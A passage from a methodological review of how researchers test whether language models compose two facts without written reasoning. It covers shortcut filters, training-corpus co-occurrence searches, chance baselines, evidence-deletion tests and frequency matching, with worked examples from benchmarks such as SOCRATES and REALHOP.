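The rule for removing questions also affects the result. Biran and colleagues drop every question that a model can answer from a shortened prompt. Yang and colleagues drop it only if the model also answers the full question correctly. In the example with 10 composed answers, their rule would remove those 10 successes and keep the 10 failures, giving 40 out of 90, or 44%. Their rule can make a model look worse at composing than it is. The effect on their published scores is probably small if models seldom answer the shortened prompt correctly and the full one incorrectly.

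Comparing questions that differ only in the person named could recover some of the discarded answers. A model that always guesses "the United States" will also give that answer for someone born in 2004, when Greece hosted the Summer Olympics. Suppose the model wrongly answers "the United States" for 10% of people born in years when another country hosted. If it guesses equally often for people born in 1984, when the United States hosted, guessing gives the right answer for about 10 of every 100 of them. If the model is right for 40 of the 100, guessing doesn't explain the other 30 or so. Those could still come from a stored answer or a link between the person's name and the country, so the comparison corrects only for guesses of a popular answer.

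### Removing the evidence for each step

Another approach is to write questions where guessing is likely to fail. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do this in *REALHOP* for questions whose facts are in the prompt. They first measure how much models depend on each fact in existing tests. A model answers a question with all the evidence, then once more for each step, with only that step's evidence removed. As a control, they remove irrelevant text of similar length to check that deletion by itself doesn't cause failures.

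Their main measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate, covers only questions that the model answers correctly when given all the evidence. For each question, they calculate the share of deletions that make the answer wrong, and then average over the questions. If a question has three pieces of evidence and the model fails only when they delete the first or the second, that question contributes 2/3.

On 790 MuSiQue questions, three current models averaged 87% accuracy with all the evidence and 87% in the control, but the necessity rate was only 27%. On HotpotQA it was 17%. Models could therefore usually answer even when the passage for one step was missing. Not all of these answers were guesses. If the passage about Namibia's first president is missing, a model may remember that he was Sam Nujoma and compose that fact with the one in the passage about his successor. A low necessity rate therefore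 shows that the model could answer without the passage, though it may still have needed the fact the passage contains.

Tao and colleagues make recall harder by replacing the people, places and works in the questions with invented ones, and by splitting some facts into pieces. They then add complete chains of facts that lead to wrong answers. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript that is in the Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote another that is in the West Museum. Looking for any museum leaves two candidates, so to answer a question about the son's manuscript, the reader has to tell the son from the nephew.

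On a sample of 73 questions, the changes to entities and evidence raised the average necessity rate from 23% to 58%, and adding the competing paths raised it to 91%. Recall and weak distractors both seem to have helped models pass the original test, although the changes to entities and evidence also altered how the evidence was written. On the full set of 790 questions, the rate rose to 94%, and the three models still answered 69–84% correctly when given all the evidence.

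A high necessity rate is convincing only when accuracy is also well above what choosing randomly among the paths would give. Suppose a model ignores the difference between son and nephew and picks one of the two museums at random. It will be right half the time. When the evidence about the son is removed, only the nephew's path is complete, so the model will probably answer "West Museum". The deletion then counts as evidence that the model needed the fact about the son, even though its original correct answer was luck.

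Tao and colleagues also wrote 216 questions set in long documents, with prompts of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens, and tested 16 models. They compared the results with the same models' scores on source questions from LongBench v2, an existing long-document test.

| Questions | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, multiple choice | 58.3% | 72.2% | 13.9 points |
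| New questions, multiple choice | 35.2% | 94.4% | 59.2 points |
| New questions, open answers, average of three runs | 26.1% | 82.6% | 56.5 points |

The range of scores widened at both ends. Claude Opus 5 rose from 70.4% to 94.4%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model on the source questions, fell from 72.2% to 38.9%. Some scores probably fell because of the competing paths, which can mislead a model that finds a plausible answer without checking every relation. In the sample of 73 shorter questions, adding such paths cut the average accuracy of six older models from 59% to 20%, but the average of three current models fell only from 93% to 83%. The multiple-choice format can't be the cause, because both sets used it.

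It is less clear how much the scores on LongBench v2 depended on guessing. Tao and colleagues took only the style of task from the source questions and built the new ones from fictional facts, so the models answered different questions in the two tests. Some of the extra spread in scores may reflect how well each model finds scattered sentences in a long document. The top scores may have improved simply because every new question has a planned chain of evidence leading to one short answer. Deleting evidence from the new questions did make three of the models fail almost every time, with necessity rates of 97–98%.

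These results don't measure latent composition, because the facts were in the prompt and the models ran the long-document test at their highest reasoning settings, which let them work through the steps in writing. The useful part for premise 3 is the question design. When a wrong answer is as easy to reach as the right one, the test exposes a model that uses only part of the question, and researchers don't have to discard any successes.

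### Chance baselines and large answer sets

A chance baseline is the score that guessing alone would achieve. With n equally likely options, it is 1/n. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the others, its accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ n

With four options, the lowest multiple-choice score in the long-document test, 35.2%, corresponds to k = 14%, and the highest, 94.4%, to k = 93%. These values assume random guessing, but models don't guess at random. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 52.6% of the new questions correctly without options. Random guessing on the rest would have raised its score to about 64% with options, but it scored 79.6%. Qwen 3.7 Max scored 26.4% without options, and random guessing would have raised that to about 45%, but it scored only 35.2%. The options probably helped Claude recognize answers it had nearly found and led Qwen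 to choose competing answers.

The baseline should therefore be the score of a guesser that uses the available clues. Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a test with ten options per question, where random guessing would score 10%. A model that never saw the passages scored 68%, and two that did see them scored 69% and 70%. Reading the passages added almost nothing, although the last two scores would look good compared with 10%. When Chen and Durrett increased the number of options, every model's score fell, and the model without passages remained close to the others.

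In tests of latent composition, models usually produce a name instead of choosing from a list, which makes lucky guesses rarer. Yang and colleagues also select relations with many possible bridges and answers, and avoid ones such as a person's blood type, which has only a few values. But a large set of possible answers helps less if a few are much more common than the rest. Suppose a test has 50 possible countries, and the United States is the right answer to 30% of the questions. A model that always answers "the United States" would score 30%, compared with 2% for random guessing. The score from always giving the most common answer to each type of question is therefore a better baseline than the score from random guessing, and experimenters can lower it by choosing questions whose answers are more evenly spread.

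Spreading the correct answers evenly across thousands of possibilities protects only against a model guessing popular answers. A model that has learned to link "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono can still answer correctly, however many other spouses it could have named.

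## Removing questions whose subject and answer appear together in training text

Many web pages about "Imagine" mention Yoko Ono, who is also a credited co-writer of the song. A model trained on those pages could learn to produce her name after the title without using anything it knows about John Lennon. For this question, researchers can hardly defend premise 4, that the model has learned no direct association from head to answer. Their case is stronger when the head and answer entities never appear in the same training document. Yang and colleagues built their test set, SOCRATES, from such questions. It was released in 2024 and appeared in the Findings of ACL in 2025.

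### How a direct link can form

A language model learns by predicting each token from the tokens before it in the same training sequence. When "Yoko Ono" follows a passage that contains "Imagine", training makes her name more likely after similar passages and may partly link it to the song title, whether or not the passage mentions Lennon. If "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" never appear in the same sequence, training cannot link them directly.

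*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) took 3,000 questions based on Wikidata, 1,000 each with two, three and four hops, and counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared together in Wikipedia and in Dolma, a large open corpus of training text. Some pairs often appeared together, while others, such as the musician Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump, rarely did.

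The counts had a similar distribution in Wikipedia and the larger corpus, Dolma, so the paper uses Wikipedia to approximate Dolma. This is encouraging for researchers who have to search a substitute for a model's real training text. But a filter has to decide about each pair separately, and the counts for a particular pair can differ between two corpora even when the overall distributions are similar. The two corpora are also not independent, because Dolma includes Wikipedia.

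### How Yang and colleagues chose the questions

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the training text of their models, so Yang and colleagues searched a proxy corpus of about 4.8 billion documents. They started with about 100,000 two-hop cases and reduced them as follows:

1. They took pairs of facts from Wikidata that share a bridge entity, choosing relations that people seldom combine in writing.
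2. They excluded further cases with rules specific to each relation, such as the name test for birthplaces and universities.
3. They searched the corpus for every accepted name of the head and answer entities, and removed a case if any document contained both.
4. They kept a case only if each of its single-hop facts did appear in the corpus.

Let N(a, b) be the number of documents that contain at least one accepted name of entity a and at least one of entity b. Treating a fact as present when some document names both of its entities, the last two steps keep a question only if

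N(e1, e3) = 0, N(e1, e2) ≥ 1 and N(e2, e3) ≥ 1.

The question about Scarlett Johansson and the Summer Olympics would almost certainly fail the first condition. The other two conditions make it likely that the model could have learned each fact. They also make the search more informative, because if a model had learned a fact only from private text, a search of public text would be a poor guide to what other text about the same people it was trained on.

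Requiring zero shared documents is strict in such a large corpus. Suppose two unrelated entities each appear in 100,000 of the 4.8 billion documents. If their appearances are independent, they will share about two documents by chance (100,000 × 100,000 ÷ 4.8 billion ≈ 2.1) and have about a 12% chance of sharing none. If each appears in 10,000 documents, the expected number is about 0.02, and the pair will nearly always survive. The filter therefore removes many pairs of famous entities even when no text connects them. This works against the knowledge check's bias towards famous entities, but the remaining questions provide little evidence about how models answer questions about the best-known people.

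The final set has 7,232 questions, about 7% of the starting number. The filter removed a larger share of some question types than others. Of the remaining questions, 6,975 have a year as the bridge entity, 166 have a country, and 91 have another kind of bridge.

### The scores and the mix of questions

Among the 2024 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a latent composability of 8.4% and GPT-4o had 7.6%. GPT-4o's composability rose to 92.8% when it wrote out its steps. The latent scores were low overall, but they varied greatly between types of question.

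| | All questions | Country bridge | Year bridge | Mean of the country and year rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the set | 7,232 | 166 | 6,975 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% | 45.1% |

GPT-4o's total is low because more than 96% of the questions have year bridges. Weighting its rates for the two question types by the number of questions gives about 7.4%, close to the published 7.6%. The small gap comes from the 91 other questions and from differences in how many questions of each type passed the knowledge check. Weighting the two types equally would raise the total for the same answers to 45.1%, about six times the published figure.

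The weighting changes which model comes first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads on the full set because it did better with years, while GPT-4o leads on the mean of the two rates because it did better with countries. Both leads are small, and the country rates come from few questions. If all 166 counted towards the score, sampling error alone would be about five or six percentage points in either direction. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several questions can share the same country and second fact. A model that can't recall one national anthem in this setting would get all the questions about that country wrong.

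The 7.6% total depends on how many year questions survived the filter, and the 45.1% total depends on an arbitrary decision to weight two question types equally, so neither measures how well GPT-4o composes facts in general. Rates for each type are more useful because each at least describes performance on a recognizable task.

Yang and colleagues also found that scores were about three times as high without their controls. Shortcuts could explain the difference, but so could a change in the mix of question types. At GPT-4o's rates, a set with 22% country questions and 78% year questions would score about 23% overall, three times 7.6%, even if no question allowed a shortcut. To estimate fairly how much shortcuts inflate a score, researchers need to compare questions of the same type, or give each type the same weight before and after filtering.

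The country rates are the strongest evidence of composition. To name the right anthem for more than 80% of these questions without composing, a model would need a very large number of direct links between subjects and answers that never appear together in 4.8 billion documents. The tests with shortened questions also make it unlikely that the model was guessing popular answers. The year rates are much weaker evidence. Suppose a question asks who won an annual prize in the year a person was born. A model that can only narrow the birth year to the right decade, and picks one of that decade's ten winners at random, will be right 10% of the time, which is above both models' year rates. Nothing suggests that the models answered this way, but partial information about the bridge could account for a success rate of 6% or 7%.

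It is unclear why countries work so much better than years. Ordinary text may often describe things by way of a country, such as a city's currency or a footballer's national team, and seldom by way of a year. An experiment by Karmim and colleagues fits this idea. They divided 100,000 invented people into two groups. During pretraining, the first group's facts appeared both singly and in combined form, while the second group's appeared only singly. In the best condition, a GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in the first group who were absent from the fine-tuning data, compared with 1% for the second group.

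Composition could work for countries and fail for years if it works only through entities that served as bridges in training. But the people in the second group had never appeared in a combined fact in any role, so we can't tell from the experiment whether prior exposure to the head or to the bridge made the difference. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the model learned associations specific to particular people instead of a reusable way of composing. They leave open whether related facts that occur near each other in ordinary long texts could have the same effect as their combined sentences.

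### An audit of Compositional Celebrities

Yang and colleagues applied the same kind of search to Compositional Celebrities, Press and colleagues' question set. For 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3%), the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one Dolma document.

That leaves 1,278 questions without a shared document. The rows in the published table also add up to 1,278, but the table gives the total as 1,728, apparently with two digits swapped. Even if 1,728 were correct, the subject and answer would appear together for 80.1% of questions, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

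The audit undermines the assumption that the question set was free of memorized answers, but it doesn't show that models had memorized 85% of the answers. A page may name an actor and the capital of her birth country because she once performed there. Short answers, such as calling codes, can match unrelated numbers in a document. Capitals and currencies also appear in text far more often than the winner of a particular prize, so many of these subject-answer pairs would probably appear together by chance in a corpus of Dolma's size.

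Removing questions whose subject and answer appear together in training text would tend to widen the compositionality gap that Press and colleagues measured, because direct associations add correct answers. The audit therefore does not explain the gap away. It matters most for the correct answers on Compositional Celebrities, which are no longer good evidence of composition without further tests.

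### When co-occurrence is harmless

A direct association can produce the right answer only if the head entity is linked more strongly to that answer than to the alternatives. Co-occurrence alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a singer and the correct prizewinner appear together in three documents, but the singer also appears in three documents with each of 50 other prizewinners. A model that relied on these links would be no more likely to choose the correct prizewinner than any of the others, but the filter would still remove the question.

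If the training data are completely known, researchers can leave the questions in and calculate how well a model could do using such links. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) did this with models trained on facts from a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations. For every two-hop question, it checked whether a single-hop fact in the training set also joined the subject and the answer. For example, a question might ask who employs a woman's husband when she works for the same company. A model could have linked her to the company through her own job.

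The subject and answer shared a single-hop fact in 528 of 6,133 held-out questions (8.6%) within the area of expertise on which a model had trained, and in 5,666 of 64,811 questions (8.7%) that crossed areas. A model using only links between entities that shared a single-hop fact could score no higher than this, even if it always picked the right linked entity, so an accuracy far above 9% must come from something else. The same paper also counted subject and answer pairs that appeared together in the two-hop training facts, and these could account for less than 5%.

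The calculation keeps every question and shows the possible error. It works well when the overlap is small, but on Compositional Celebrities it would give an upper limit of 85.3%, higher than almost any score a model would achieve. It also requires all the training data, which researchers don't have for commercial models.

Removing harmless pairs weakens an estimate of how often models compose more than it weakens a claim that they can. A correct answer to a remaining question is still good evidence of composition. But the remaining questions concern less famous entities and different relations, which may be easier or harder for models to compose for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

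### Links that a search can miss

The opposite error is more serious for premise 4, because it leaves questions in the set that a model can answer from a direct association. A search of public documents can miss such a link in several ways:

- The list of accepted names may lack one that writers use. A page about "Imagine" that mentions only "Yoko" would teach a model the connection, but a search for her full name would not find it.
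- A page in another language or script may name both entities. A list of English names won't match a Japanese article on the song, although a multilingual model might transfer the link into English.
- The developer may have trained on licensed, purchased or machine-written text that is absent from any public corpus.
- Two short documents may share a training sequence. Developers often join short texts to fill a sequence, so two names can share one even when they come from different documents. Such accidental pairings are unlikely to repeat, and a single one probably teaches the model very little.

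Indirect links are a harder problem, because no list of names can remove them. A model might extend a link from similar entities, as was possible in the BERT experiment of 2020, or it might connect a person with a type of person and that type with an answer. For instance, it might associate an actor's name with stars of the 1950s, and that generation with a certain Olympic host. It could then reach the answer without working out the actor's year of birth, even if the actor's name and the host never appear together in the training text.

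The search also covers only text that was available when Yang and colleagues ran it. SOCRATES has been public since 2024, and people may have copied its questions and answers into other pages. A model trained in 2026 could have seen pairs that were absent then. Researchers would have to repeat the search on newer text to reuse the set with a new model.

A simpler test, which needs no corpus, replaces the head entity with one that has a different bridge and checks whether the model still gives the original answer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) used this test in a study of how to rewrite facts so that models can combine them. Before any rewriting, the model kept its original answer after the swap for 7.9% of the questions. Excluding those questions lowered accuracy only from 75% to 74% before the rewriting and from 89% to 88% after it.

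The swap is a good test for popular-answer guesses, because a model that always names Yoko Ono when asked for a performer's spouse will name her for any song. But it can't replace the search, because a model with a direct link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono will stop naming her when the song changes, just as a composing model would. The swap therefore supports premise 3 but doesn't settle premise 4.

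### Checks with Google Search and OLMo

Yang and colleagues made two further checks that address some of these weaknesses. In the first, they used Google Search to look for heads and answers that appear together on web pages outside their corpus. Accounting for these results lowered latent composability by a relative average of 3%, which would take a score of 8.4% to about 8.1%. Few of the successes therefore seem to depend on pairs that the corpus search missed and Google could find.

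The check mainly addresses the concern that 4.8 billion documents were too few. It does much less to rule out private training data, which Google doesn't index, or indirect links. It also uses the same list of names as the first search, so if "Yoko" is missing from the list, a search for "Yoko Ono" may still miss a relevant page. Even so, a large drop would have been a serious problem for SOCRATES, and Yang and colleagues didn't find one.

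The second check was based on when abilities appear during training. The Allen Institute for AI published OLMo 7B's training text, Dolma, and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can therefore ask each checkpoint a two-hop question and its two single-hop questions. If the model composes, it should get the two-hop answer right only after it has learned both facts. A correct answer before then must come from a shortcut or a lucky guess.

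OLMo gave the correct two-hop answer at some checkpoint in 13 of the 110 eligible cases. In 12 of those 13, it did so after it had learned both facts, as composition predicts. If the three abilities appeared in random order, the two-hop answer would come last a third of the time, and the chance of it coming last in at least 12 of 13 cases would be about 1 in 60,000.

Some kinds of memorization could also make a composed answer appear last, because models tend to learn rarer facts later, and a composed fact about a celebrity is usually rarer in the training text than either of its parts. This explanation is less plausible for OLMo than for GPT-4o, because researchers can search OLMo's actual training text instead of a proxy. But the search could still miss names that aren't on the list and indirect links between the subject and the answer.

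Thirteen successes are also few, and counting success at any checkpoint is generous because a model whose guesses change between checkpoints has many chances to be right once. Correct answers that persisted at later checkpoints would be more convincing. The OLMo result supports the claim that some composition develops during pretraining, but it is too small to estimate how much.

### Newer models and unlikely combinations

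Tests of models from 2025 and 2026 have mostly used unusual combinations of facts instead of filtering questions against a corpus. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) uses the numerical answer to one fact to choose a second fact. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to retrieve the atomic number, add it to 1900 and recall the laureate for that year.

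Hardly anyone would write down the answer to such a question. Even if an almanac lists both rubidium and the laureate, it also lists rubidium alongside all the other laureates. Co-occurrence is therefore unlikely to favour the right answer, so the design still works if some documents contain both the subject and the answer. Greenblatt also avoided steps so familiar that the model may treat them as one name, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson. The questions were chosen so that a model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

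Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. A recent model can therefore recall the facts and interpret the wording. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60%.

The last two figures come from prompts that ended with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Without filler, Claude Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. Premise 2 holds with and without filler because the models never wrote an intermediate step. The comparison shows that a model can fail without filler because it had too little computation, not only because it can't combine the facts.

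Gemini's score has an extra risk of being inflated because Greenblatt couldn't switch off the model's reasoning. He wrote the start of the model's reply for it and marked an answer wrong whenever the provider returned any reasoning text. Some reasoning might have remained hidden, and he estimates a slightly under 10% chance that this greatly inflated the score.

The mix of questions also mattered here. On a narrower set with only questions about chemical elements and the order in which US states joined the union, Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, which cut Gemini's lead from 29 percentage points to one. Greenblatt thinks Gemini may be especially good at recalling award winners, though he says he has low confidence in this explanation.

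These scores can't be compared directly with the SOCRATES results, because the questions require a small calculation as well as two facts, and nobody searched a corpus for their heads and answers appearing together. But many of them pass through a year, and GPT-4o succeeded on only 5.7% of the SOCRATES questions with that kind of bridge. Gemini 3 Pro is unlikely to have reached 60% overall if it failed nearly all such questions, unless they were a small part of the set. The weakness with years in 2024 was therefore probably not a permanent limit of language models.

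In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 new questions and ran each one at least 20 times on each of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. He told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 answers per model.

Several questions share an ending and differ only in the number of steps before it. The answer to the shortest is the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after.

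| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The correct element is the same in all four versions, so if Astra were guessing a common element, its score would not have to fall as the description of the city got longer. The decline suggests that Astra has to work through at least some of the added steps. Sol's 30% on the shortest version could include some lucky guesses, since surnames have few letters and only a few elements are plausible answers.

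Subramani calls the test unsystematic, and he chose the questions in this comparison because he found them especially instructive. He suspects that the improvement comes from looping in Astra, in which the model passes information through some of the same layers more than once. Looping could overcome the problem that Biran and colleagues described in *Hopping Too Late*, in which a model works out the bridge entity only after the layers that store the second fact. On the next pass, the model could use the bridge entity to retrieve the second fact from those layers.

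He published the questions on the forum LessWrong without their answers, so that future models would not learn the answers from the page.

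## Matching questions for how often their terms appear in training text

Two-hop questions that pass a co-occurrence filter can still differ greatly in how often their terms appear in training text. One question's bridge entity may appear in a million documents, and another's in only fifty. If a model answers the first question correctly and misses the second, it may be equally able to combine facts for both but recall the rarer name less reliably.

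Frequency matching controls for this difference by comparing questions whose entities, relations and answers are about equally common in the training text. The SOCRATES filter instead removes any question whose head and answer entities appear together. The filter supports premise 4 (that the model has learned no direct association) for each question separately, while matching makes comparisons between groups of questions fairer. Researchers can filter first and then match the questions that remain.

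### Bands, matched pairs and regression

Unequal term frequencies can look like a difference in composition. Suppose a model answers 400 two-hop questions that have all passed the knowledge check and the shortcut filters. Half ask for the spouse of a song's performer, and half for the spouse of a novel's author.

| Documents naming the bridge entity | Songs, correct | Novels, correct |
|---|---|---|
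| 10,000 or more | 80 of 160 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| All questions | 84 of 200 (42%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |

Within each frequency band, the model composes through performers and through authors at the same rate. Its overall rate is more than twice as high for performers, a 24-point difference, only because more of the songs have famous bridge entities.

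Comparing questions within frequency bands is simple, but a wide band can still group names that differ greatly in frequency. In the top band, for example, performers might appear in a million documents on average and authors in only 20,000. Narrower bands reduce this difference but contain fewer questions.

The experimenter can match each novel question with a song question that has similar term counts, then discard the unmatched questions. The example allows 40 pairs with common bridges and 40 with rare ones. Both types of question would then score about 30%, but 240 of the 400 questions would go unused.

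Regression keeps all the questions and estimates how accuracy changes with the counts. If p is the probability of a correct answer and N(x) is the number of documents that name x, a simple version is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂ log N(e1) + b₃ log N(e2) + b₄ log N(e3)

where T is 1 for songs and 0 for novels. The coefficient b₁ is the difference between songs and novels that remains when the counts are equal, and in the example it should be close to zero. Logarithms make a rise from 10 to 100 documents count as much as a rise from 100 to 1,000. The weakness of regression is that it gives an answer even when the groups hardly overlap. If nearly all performers were more common than nearly all authors, b₁ would depend on the assumed shape of the curve, because there would be few comparable questions.

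### Early evidence from arithmetic and rare facts

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models do arithmetic better with numbers that are common in their training text. They used GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, and counted how often numbers appear in the Pile, the public collection of text it was trained on. They defined the performance gap as accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms minus accuracy on the least frequent 10%. The table shows results with 16 solved examples in the prompt.

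| Task | Average accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 40.9% | 73.3 points |
| Addition | 88.6% | 16.4 points |
| Converting years to months | 56.7% | 58.7 points |
| Converting decades to years | 100% | 0 points |

The gap depends on how often the first number appears in the training text for multiplication and addition, and on how often the number appears near the unit of time for conversions. Even the "rare" numbers in the arithmetic tasks appeared millions of times, so they were not new to the model.

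Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to multiply should do about equally well with 23 and 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. They say they are not making a causal claim. Common numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 73 for reasons unrelated to memory. Comparing 23 with 24 largely removes the difference in size, although 24 has more factors and appears in more multiplication tables.

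In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) grouped questions about single-hop facts by the number of relevant training documents, in bands that rise by a factor of ten. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% with about 10 such documents to over 55% with about 10,000.

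One explanation is that questions about rare facts are harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested this on people, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text. This makes it unlikely that the rare questions were confusing. But because these people could read the relevant passage, the result can't show whether the facts themselves are harder to memorize.

Matched pairs can test more directly whether a model answers from an association between words regardless of the question. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) compared the object that appears most often with a subject to the next most frequent object, keeping the subject and the wording the same. They measured how much more often the model predicted the first. Some prompts asked for a different relation, as in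 "Paris is not the capital of", so a model that still answered "France" was relying on the association between the names rather than the relation in the prompt.

The difference was 18.5 percentage points for BERT-base, compared with 0.2 for a simulated model that always gave the true answer. Averaged over 25 versions of BERT, it was close to zero for a person's occupation and almost 58 points for a product's manufacturer, so a single rate for "memorization" would hide how much it varies by relation.

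Elazar and colleagues also adjusted for how often each pair appeared together, using five bands. The top band includes every pair that shares more than 1,000 sentences, so Paris with France (31,535) and Paris with Germany (3,042) are grouped together. Part of the measured effect may come from differences in counts within a band. They also acknowledge that their causal estimates rely on the assumption that they measured everything that affects both the counts and the predictions. No test can confirm this assumption.

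*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) extends the idea from the frequency of terms to the likelihood of a whole answer. One of its tasks is decoding rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Decoding an ordinary sentence takes the same steps as decoding an equally long string of unrelated words, so if a model decodes the ordinary sentence more accurately, the likelihood of the output must be helping. The model need not have memorized the sentence, because it could decode some letters and guess the rest. A two-hop answer can also be part composition and part guess, for example if the model narrows the bridge entity down to a few candidates and then picks the most common answer.

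### Counting terms in open corpora

Matching depends on accurate counts. Infini-gram, a search index for large collections of text, counts how often an exact sequence of tokens occurs. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses its indexes of the Pile and of the main pretraining text of OLMo 2. A query takes about 30 milliseconds. The count for a sentence is a minimum, because an exact search misses copies with a different quotation mark or line break, and the index omits the last stage of OLMo 2's pretraining. A broken query also looks like a count of zero, so researchers need to check zeros by searching for a sequence they know is present.

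For names, an exact count can also be too high. A search for the song "Imagine" also finds unrelated sentences that begin with that word. *LMEnt* (2025) addresses this with a pretraining corpus annotated with each mention of an entity. Kandpal and colleagues used software that links names to entities, but when they read a sample of 300 documents it had matched to questions, 40% contained nothing relevant.

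Researchers can count terms by document or by training sequence. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted pairs of names within the sequences that OLMo had actually processed, because training often splits a long document. Searching about two trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took 900 processors about a day. Counts based on whole documents were very close to these, so document counts, which take less computation, are probably good enough for most matching.

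*OLMoTrace* (2025) starts with a passage that an OLMo model has written and finds word-for-word matches in the model's full training data, including data from the later training stages. This can reveal that a supposedly composed answer repeats a sentence from training. Like infini-gram, it misses paraphrases, so finding no match doesn't show that the answer is new.

Few models come with text that researchers can search this way. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025), which looks for memorization in the individual tokens of written reasoning, was limited to models with fully indexed pretraining text. For other models, researchers have to use substitutes, such as counts from another corpus. Kandpal and colleagues offer some support for using such counts. They ranked questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five text collections,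 and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. These figures concern single facts, and counts for rarer pairs of names could differ more between collections.

Popularity is a weaker substitute for counts of terms in training text. *Beyond Questions* (2026) groups entities by the number of statements about them in Wikidata. GPT-5.4 recalled 34% of the known facts about entities in the least popular group and 47% in the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. For DeepSeek V3.2, both shares rose. Researchers therefore can't use the effect of popularity on one model to correct the scores of another.

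### Counts and reasoning in newer models

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied regression to questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. These questions have no bridge entity, but answering them properly requires two facts. Larger countries tend to appear more often in text (r = 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model can often answer correctly by choosing the more common name.

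Chan and colleagues predicted each of the model's choices from the ratio of the two names' counts in training text, the names' order in the question, and the ratio of the true values. They also asked for the smaller entity, which usually makes the more common name wrong. At the first public checkpoint of OLMo 2 32B, the ratio of counts was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller entity. The model was therefore probably choosing familiar names rather than using partial knowledge of the values. On the country-area task, its choices later began to follow the true areas.

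The regression can show that a model's choices follow the true areas, but not how the model makes those choices. A model that had memorized many comparisons would make the same choices as one that looked up two areas and compared them.

The link between models' outputs and phrase counts can disappear on mathematical word problems. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compared the outputs of Pythia models with statistics of pairs of related phrases in their training text, and found no significant relation on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This result would be expected if the models worked out their answers, but also if they had memorized patterns that pairs of phrases don't capture.

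### Why composition can depend on frequency

Razeghi and colleagues suggest that a model may have to perform equally well on questions with common and rare terms before anyone can claim that it reasons. This condition is too strict for latent composition, because a model has to retrieve both facts before it can join them, and it may retrieve common facts more reliably.

For each of 25 relations, Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single linear mapping of the model's internal representations could replace the model's own step from subject to object. The mapping worked better for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together more often in the training text (r = 0.82). In OLMo-7B, it worked almost perfectly once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times. Frequent facts thus seem to have more linear representations, which could make them easier to use as steps in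 a longer computation.

Suppose a model composes every answer and, while answering a two-hop question, retrieves each common fact 90% of the time and each rare fact 60% of the time. If the two retrievals are independent, it will correctly answer 81% of the questions that combine two common facts (0.9 × 0.9) and 36% of those that combine two rare facts (0.6 × 0.6). The gap is 45 points even though the model has stored no composed answers. The knowledge check doesn't remove this gap, because a model can pass it on two facts and still recall one less reliably than the other within a longer question.

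Testing which count predicts success is more informative. Accuracy should depend on how often each single-hop fact appears, N(e1, e2) and N(e2, e3), if the model composes, and on how often the head and answer appear together, N(e1, e3), if it has stored the answer. Where a filter has made N(e1, e3) zero, any remaining frequency effect is more likely to come from recalling the single-hop facts, although the search may have missed some links between head and answer.

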